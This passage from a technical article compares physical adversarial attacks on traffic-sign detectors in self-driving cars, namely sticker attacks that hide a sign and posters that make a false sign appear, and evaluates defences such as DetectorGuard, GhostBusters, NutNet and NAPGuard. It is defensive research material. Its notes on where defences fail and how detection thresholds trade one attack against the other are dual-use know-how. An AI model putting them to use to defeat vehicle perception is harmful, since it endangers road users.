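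The guarantee is limited for road signs. It covers only patches that meet the assumptions, and a poster over the whole sign would leave none of the original for the classifier to recognise. Of the three image collections, only MS COCO has stop signs as a class. An alert also indicates only that something may be hidden, not that it is a stop sign.

The method doesn't protect against false signs either, because it looks for objects that have no box, and an appearing attack produces a box where there is no real sign. The designers could also discard every box that the classifier doesn't confirm, but the car would then lose a real sign whenever either model missed it. Requiring a camera and a map to agree has the same drawback.

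### Checks on signs that may be false

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi and colleagues proposed GhostBusters, a defence against projected objects such as a speed limit sign projected from a drone. It checks objects that the detector has already reported. Four small neural networks examine an object's light, surface, surroundings and depth, and another model combines their results to decide whether the object is real.

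This design can't recover a hidden sign because it examines only what the detector has found. It also has no proof like DetectorGuard's, so its performance on one set of projections doesn't guarantee the same performance on new ones. Printed posters are harder to identify as fake than projections because they reflect daylight as a real sign does, and so lack some of the clues that reveal a projection.

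Ma and colleagues tested defences against their own printed-style images, using YOLO v5. Three of these look for suspicious patches in the image and remove or mask them:

| Defence | False signs still detected | Real signs still detected |
|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 83% | 97% |
| SAC | 58% | Not reported |
| NutNet | 44% | 4% |

NAPGuard had little effect on either real signs or the attack, which had succeeded in about 82% of cases in the main digital test. NutNet roughly halved the attack's success rate, but a car using it would miss 96% of unaltered signs, a higher miss rate than most of the hiding attacks cause. If a study measured only how many false signs got through, NutNet would look like the best of the three defenses.

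Simpler measures, such as image compression and blurring, reduced the attack's success only when applied strongly, and some attacks still worked. Another defence, ContraNet, checks for inconsistencies between what an image means and the features the detector responds to. It caught attack images without text but missed some with text, though people might not have been able to read it.

Ma and colleagues suggest defending against false signs by making detectors give more weight to text. This might help against both attacks, because people rely heavily on the word "STOP", so a hiding attack has to leave it legible to drivers and an appearing attack has to leave it out. The idea still needs testing, since a pattern could make the letters unreadable to the software but not to people, and a camera can't resolve the word from far away.

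### How memory changes the defender's task

Spatial memory makes hiding easier to defend against than false signs, because a single window in which the attack fails is enough to recover a real sign. Wang and colleagues leave testing defences to future work, but a hypothetical example illustrates the difference. Suppose a carmaker wants each attack to succeed on no more than 5% of approaches, and each approach has five independent windows. The hiding attack has to work in all five, so it can work in up to 55% of windows ($0.55^5\approx 0.05$). The appearing attack needs only one, so the limit is about 1% ($1-0.99^5\approx 0.05$). If all five windows always gave the same result, the limit would be 5% for both.

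Memory also affects the choice of threshold. Suppose that with a higher threshold, the car detects an unaltered sign in 60% of windows instead of 95%. It would still detect the sign in at least one of five windows on 99% of approaches. A carmaker could therefore raise the threshold to avoid false signs, and drivers would hardly notice the extra misses, but an attacker could then hide a sign with stickers more easily.

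False alerts from a defence like DetectorGuard also add up as a car approaches a sign. If the defence raises a false alert in 1% of windows, and a single alert is enough to make the car react, the car will react without cause on about 5% of approaches.

### What a joint study would have to hold constant

Most conditions, such as the car, the substitute model, the speed and the light, are easy to match. Both objects should also target the same class of sign, unlike Jia and colleagues' 40 and 5 km/h signs, and researchers should put about equal effort into designing each pattern.

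Both attacks need to be tested at more than one threshold, because any single value may favour one of the goals. On an academic detector, researchers can record all the scores once and calculate both success rates at many thresholds without extra filming. They can do the same for two controls, an unaltered sign and a harmless poster. If one detector had lower success rates for both attacks than another at some threshold, with no more errors on the controls, it would be the safer choice for either goal.

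Researchers should also test any defence on both attacks and both controls. This would have exposed NutNet's problem with real signs immediately, and it would show whether filtering out false signs makes hiding real ones easier.

The printed objects used in the two attacks can't be made fully equal. Zhao and colleagues covered 20% to 25% of a stop sign with stickers but used a 60 by 60 cm poster for the appearing attack. On an octagonal sign 76 cm wide, the stickers would cover about 1,000 to 1,200 square centimetres, while the poster covers 3,600. Even with equal areas, the tasks would differ, because stickers have to counteract the visible features of a real sign, while a poster doesn't have to counteract those features but can't use them either. It would be fairer to test several sizes of each and report how success changes with size.
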